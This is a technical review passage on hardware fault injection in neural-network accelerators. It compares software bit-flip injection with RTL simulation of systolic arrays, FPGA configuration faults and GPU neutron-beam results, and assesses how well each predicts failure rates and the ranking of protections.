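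Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated a weight-stationary array with 8-bit inputs and weights. Each unit multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a 32-bit partial result that flows down the column. Below the array, one 32-bit accumulator per column adds up the partial results of successive passes and the bias. The sum then goes through requantisation, a lookup table for the activation function, and a pooling unit.

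For each image, the simulator first ran a fault-free inference. It then repeated the inference many times, each time flipping one bit of a chosen register at a random clock cycle, and compared each result with the fault-free one. Jonckers and colleagues recorded separately how often the output numbers changed and how often the predicted class changed. The table shows the highest chance of a changed class, which always occurred in a 32-bit register.

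| Network | Images | Accuracy without faults | Highest chance that one flip changes the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | MNIST digits | 96.9% | about 25% |
| LeNet (convolutional) | MNIST digits | 98.6% | about 2.5% |
| LeNet (convolutional) | CIFAR-10 photographs | 70.8% | up to 30% |

Flips in the 8-bit input and weight registers, and in the registers after the accumulator, rarely changed the predicted class in any of the three networks. Flips in the pooling register did often change the output numbers, as almost 18% of them did in LeNet on MNIST with a 2×2 array. This register is exposed for a long time because it holds the largest value seen so far, but it has only 8 bits and is used only in the early layers.

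Jonckers and colleagues attribute the tenfold drop between the first two networks to LeNet's greater redundancy, and the rise on CIFAR-10 to that network's lower accuracy. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not isolate either cause, because the first two networks also differ in their types of layer and the two LeNets also differ in dataset. Testing one network at several stages of its training would separate the effect of accuracy from that of the dataset.

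Results for this work vary by network, so quoted figures need checking against the network they describe. The abstract of a conference talk by Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) gave maximum chances of 1% for the 32-bit array registers and 3% for the accumulator. These are close to the paper's results for LeNet on MNIST, but about a tenth of its results for the other two networks.

### Where the simulations agree with the software experiments

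The 32-bit tensors were more sensitive than the 8-bit ones in the software experiments, and the RTL simulations showed the same for running sums. The simulations didn't cover biases, because none of the register groups holds a bias. The two results are also not fully independent, because the same group of researchers ran both kinds of experiment, and both leave out control logic and stored data.

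The simulations also account for when a flip occurs. A flip in a 32-bit array register matters only if the register holds a useful partial result in that cycle. The accumulator, which holds its total throughout, was more sensitive than these registers, although it is also 32 bits wide. One sum in the example layer has 144 products, so it takes 18 passes through an array with eight rows and 72 through an array with two.

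They also found that flips in the 32-bit array registers did less harm in larger arrays. If an array with 16 times as many units finishes an inference in a sixteenth of the time, it receives the same number of upsets per inference as the smaller array. A lower chance of harm per upset then means fewer wrong answers.

Large arrays do not always have this advantage. *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages* (Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues, 2026) compared arrays from 32×32 to 256×256 units for each layer of VGG-19, an image classifier. The smallest array was the most reliable in eight of the 16 convolutional layers, and the largest in only three. The arrays were output-stationary and used 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the paper averaged its figures over input, weight and output registers. Any of these differences could explain why the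 results conflict. A designer therefore has to test the array size on the actual design.

### Weighting faults by time in a register

Hardware faults are also more likely to hit layers that hold values in registers for longer. A fully connected layer that adds 1,440 products per output keeps each running sum in the accumulator ten times as long as the example layer, which adds 144. But a program that draws bits evenly from all the tensors gives a sum in either layer the same chance of a fault.

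This might help to explain a large gap between the software and RTL results. In CCDF, the digit classifier of Vinck and colleagues, about one answer changed per 2,500 random flips. If 70% of those flips hit accumulators and caused all the damage, the rate would be one per 1,750 accumulator flips. In the RTL simulation of LeNet on MNIST, the highest rate was one in 40. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but uniform draws put most faults in the large feature maps of the early layers, where one wrong value among thousands does little harm. Draws over time put more faults in the long sums near the output.

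*Thales* offers a way to correct for this. Tyagi and colleagues picture a grid with one row per register and one column per clock cycle. An upset lands on a random cell, and the probability that it hits a particular value is the share of cells that the value occupies. If all registers are equally sensitive and always in use, this works out at

$$p = \text{layer's share of running time} \times \text{share of registers of that type} \times \frac{1}{\text{values of that type in the layer}}$$

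They estimated a layer's share of the running time from its share of the network's multiplications. They found the share of registers by synthesising a 32×32 output-stationary array and counting its registers. The table compares their result with the tensor bits of the example layer.

| Type of value | Share of the example layer's tensor bits | Share of the array's registers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | 2.6% | 30.6% (weights) |
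| Inputs | 8.9% | 30.6% |
| Accumulators and outputs | 88.6% | 21.9% |
| Control | 0% | 17.0% |

Drawing faults uniformly over the tensors would put about one in 40 into the weights, whereas 30.6% of upsets in this array's registers would hit weights. If the example layer takes 10% of the running time, an upset hits a given weight with probability 0.1 × 0.306 / 4,608, or 6.6 × 10⁻⁶, and a given output value with probability 6.7 × 10⁻⁷.

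Tyagi and colleagues checked the formula against RTL simulation. They injected all 2.63 billion possible faults for one synthetic convolution and sampled 332,000 fault sites for layers from four real networks. The calculated and simulated probabilities had a correlation of 0.9998. The formula was least accurate for fully connected layers, with an error of 6.4%, because these layers used only 74% of the hardware on average. Correcting for the idle registers reduced the error to 4%.

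A tool with fault nodes could sample faults this way without RTL simulation. It would first choose a layer with probability proportional to its number of multiplications, then a register type with probability proportional to the number of such registers in the design, and finally a random value and bit. Choosing the layer doesn't require a chip design.

### RTL accuracy at nearly the speed of software

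RTL simulation is slow mainly because it models the whole chip, including parts unrelated to the fault. Tonetto and colleagues took 1 hour and 16 minutes to simulate ResNet50's first convolution on a complete chip with an 8×8 Gemmini array, but only 5.86 seconds when they simulated the array alone.

Their tool, ENFOR-SA, goes further and simulates only a small piece of one layer:

1. PyTorch runs a quantised network normally until it reaches the chosen layer.
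2. The tool cuts out one block of inputs and one block of weights, small enough to fill the array once.
3. A C++ model of the array, generated from its RTL description, multiplies the two blocks while the tool flips one bit in one register in one cycle.
4. The results go back into the layer's output, and PyTorch finishes the inference.

The flip relies on the regular structure of the array, in which most registers copy the register of a neighbouring unit. The C++ model updates the registers in reverse order, so the target register copies its source before the source receives a new value. The tool corrupts the source just before the update, so the target copies the faulty value and the source then receives the correct one. HDFIT, an older tool, adds fault code to every assignment in the hardware description and took about twice as long. Given the same inputs and faults, both tools produced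 identical outputs.

Tonetto and colleagues injected nearly 42 million faults into ten networks, using ImageNet images. The RTL campaign took an average of 9.91 hours per network, compared with 9.55 hours for a campaign that flipped bits only in software variables. The average slowdown was 6% and the largest was 14.7%. The table shows the share of faults that changed the predicted label for five of the networks, and the average for all ten.

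| Network | Software faults | RTL faults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T (transformer) | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
| ResNet18 | 1.76% | 0.64% | 2.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |
| ResNeXt64 | 1.02% | 0.19% | 5.4 |
| Average of ten | 2.98% | 0.55% | 5.4 |

Software faults looked more than five times as harmful as hardware faults because they skip the masking that happens in hardware. A software flip always hits a value in use, whereas a flip in a register may happen while the register is idle, or corrupt a weight that is then multiplied by zero. The ratio varies too much between networks to correct a software result by dividing it by five.

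The software baseline flipped bits in the variables of an ordinary PyTorch program, so the factor of five does not carry over directly to a tool with 32-bit accumulator nodes. The "RTL accuracy" applies only to the array. Cai and colleagues unfairly list ENFOR-SA among software-only studies, but it does leave out the memories, the circuits that move data and the chip's main controller, and therefore the faults that crash a whole system.

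The extra 6% of time is worthwhile for a designer whose chip contains a systolic array with available RTL code. ENFOR-SA has public code and accepts pre-trained PyTorch models.

### Flips that change the circuit itself

FPGAs can have faults that neither tensors nor registers represent. These reprogrammable chips store the description of their circuit in configuration memory. A bit flip there can rewire part of the accelerator, which then computes wrongly until the device reloads its configuration.

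In *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025) injected faults into AMD's DPU on a Kria KV260 board. AMD keeps the DPU's design confidential, so the researchers first worked out which part of the configuration memory holds the accelerator. They then flipped random bits in that part, reprogrammed the board with each faulty configuration, and compared the results with those of bit flips inside the network model. Across fourteen networks, the hardware faults revealed critical weaknesses that the model-level faults did not.

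This evidence applies mainly to FPGAs. An ordinary chip's wiring is fixed, so only a physical defect could have a similar effect. But for an FPGA in space, Buccellato and colleagues call configuration flips the dominant cause of malfunctions, so an experiment that injects faults only into tensors would leave out the main risk.

### Comparisons from 2022 to 2024

The older comparisons used different hardware and mostly found the opposite error to ENFOR-SA, with software injection making networks look too robust.

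In *Thales* (2022), Tyagi and colleagues found that flips injected with PyTorchFI lowered AlexNet's average accuracy by only 0.7%. The drop was 11.4% when they weighted faults by how long data stays in a register and included control faults. Most of the difference came from crashes, which they counted as zero accuracy. In NVIDIA's NVDLA accelerator, 11.3% of the registers control the whole chip, so faults in those registers alone could account for nearly all of the drop.

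Without those control faults, software injection instead gave slightly lower accuracy than the corrected method, because it lets a flipped weight damage too many outputs. *Thales* and ENFOR-SA therefore agree that software injection overstates the damage from data faults, although the gap in ENFOR-SA is much larger. Whether software injection is too harsh or too mild overall depends on how much a crash matters to the user, since a self-driving car may have no time to restart, while a satellite that sorts images can reboot and process the image again.

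Experiments on graphics processors showed a different reason for mild results. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues fired neutrons at NVIDIA processors during matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. In most cases one particle corrupted several elements of the result, often a whole rectangular block. These processors run threads in groups of 32, and a fault in the circuit that schedules a group can corrupt the results of all 32. Error-correcting memory removed many of the errors in single elements and lines, but not the block errors.

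They then tried to reproduce the beam results in software, with four kinds of fault in the program's instructions:

- one flipped bit in one result
- one result replaced by a random value
- a random value in all 32 threads of a group
- a zero in all 32 threads of a group

On YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in pictures, a mix of all four kinds of fault caused critical errors about as often as the beam did. The mix caused 3.53 times as many as single bit flips alone in 16-bit floating point and 8.66 times as many in 32-bit. The match with the beam is partly due to the experiment's design, because the injection runs used only video frames that had already produced critical errors in the beam. The comparison between single flips and the mix does not have this problem, since both used the same frames.

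The only comparison that found good agreement was also the weakest test. In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared their PyTorch tool MRFI with Saca-FI, a simulator that models an accelerator's architecture, on the image classifier VGG-16. With both tools, most classification errors came from flips in the high exponent bits, and accuracy fell in a similar way as the number of flips rose. Huang and colleagues attributed the remaining differences to data flow and compilation, which MRFI does not model. But an 8-bit network would have been a harder test, because this one ran in 32-bit floating point, where a flip in a high exponent bit is so destructive that almost any injector would produce the same pattern.

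Randomly scattered bit flips do not imitate a permanent hardware fault, even when they occur at the same rate. In 2024, Esposito and colleagues counted how often each permanent fault in a graphics processor changed a value, then flipped bits in PyTorch at that rate. At about one bit in 100,000, weight flips lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy from 81.28% to 66.56%, while faults in the arithmetic units lowered it to 34.32%.

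The same study has the strongest evidence that software injection can lead to choosing the wrong protection, but it is inconsistent about which protection is best. For MobileNetV2, Swap ReLU6 protects best against weight flips and Adaptive Clipper against the hardware-level faults, according to the results section, but the conclusion reverses the two. A third method, Ranger, did best under faults in the arithmetic units when measured by accuracy instead of the share of critical errors. The study is reliable evidence that the ranking changes with the type of fault, but not of which method is best.

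### Software injection as an early ranking

People who defend software injection usually argue that designers use it before they have a chip, when they need to rank options rather than predict failure rates. Vinck and colleagues discuss the limits of simulating upsets in deep-learning libraries (*Proceedings of SPAICE2024*, European Space Agency, 2024, pp. 345–349).

Ahmadilivani and colleagues compared four ways of assessing accelerators built from dot-product units, ranging from detailed logic simulation to Petri nets, which model a system as an abstract network of events. They recommend the abstract models for early design estimates, and logic simulation or FPGA emulation when the results have to be accurate. However, even their abstract models describe the hardware to some extent, which a PyTorch tensor does not.

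Software and RTL fault injection seem to rank networks by vulnerability in a reasonably similar order. For the ten networks in the ENFOR-SA study, the two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order. ResNeXt32 is the most robust in both, and the same three networks are the most vulnerable, though in a different order. A designer could use software injection to drop the worst candidates, but not to choose between two that score alike. ResNeXt64, for example, moves from sixth most vulnerable under software faults to ninth under RTL faults.

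The finding that a flip in a 32-bit sum does more harm than a flip in an 8-bit value also holds in hardware. RTL simulation supports it, and it follows from the arithmetic of requantisation, which is the same in a tensor and a register. The ranking of the 8-bit tensors by harm lacks this support. It differed between the two networks that Vinck and colleagues tested, and it can also change with a chip's mix of registers.

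Tensor-level faults do not reliably predict failure rates in hardware or how protections rank there. The predicted rates were too high by a factor of 1.6 to 11 in one study and too low in others, and the rankings changed with the type of fault. Fault-aware training is also a protection, but Vinck and colleagues measured its benefit with the same kind of software fault that they used in training, and none of the hardware-level comparisons includes a network trained this way. ENFOR-SA would be a practical way to test one, although its Gemmini array differs from the accelerator that Jonckers and colleagues simulated.

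More realistic faults also help little if the test images are a poor sample. Ahmadilivani and colleagues found that for vision transformers, choosing images by the network's confidence in them changed the failure rate up to tenfold, in both neutron-beam tests and software injection. Small random samples, which most studies use, can badly underestimate the failure rate. For these networks, the choice of images can matter as much as the choice between software and RTL faults.
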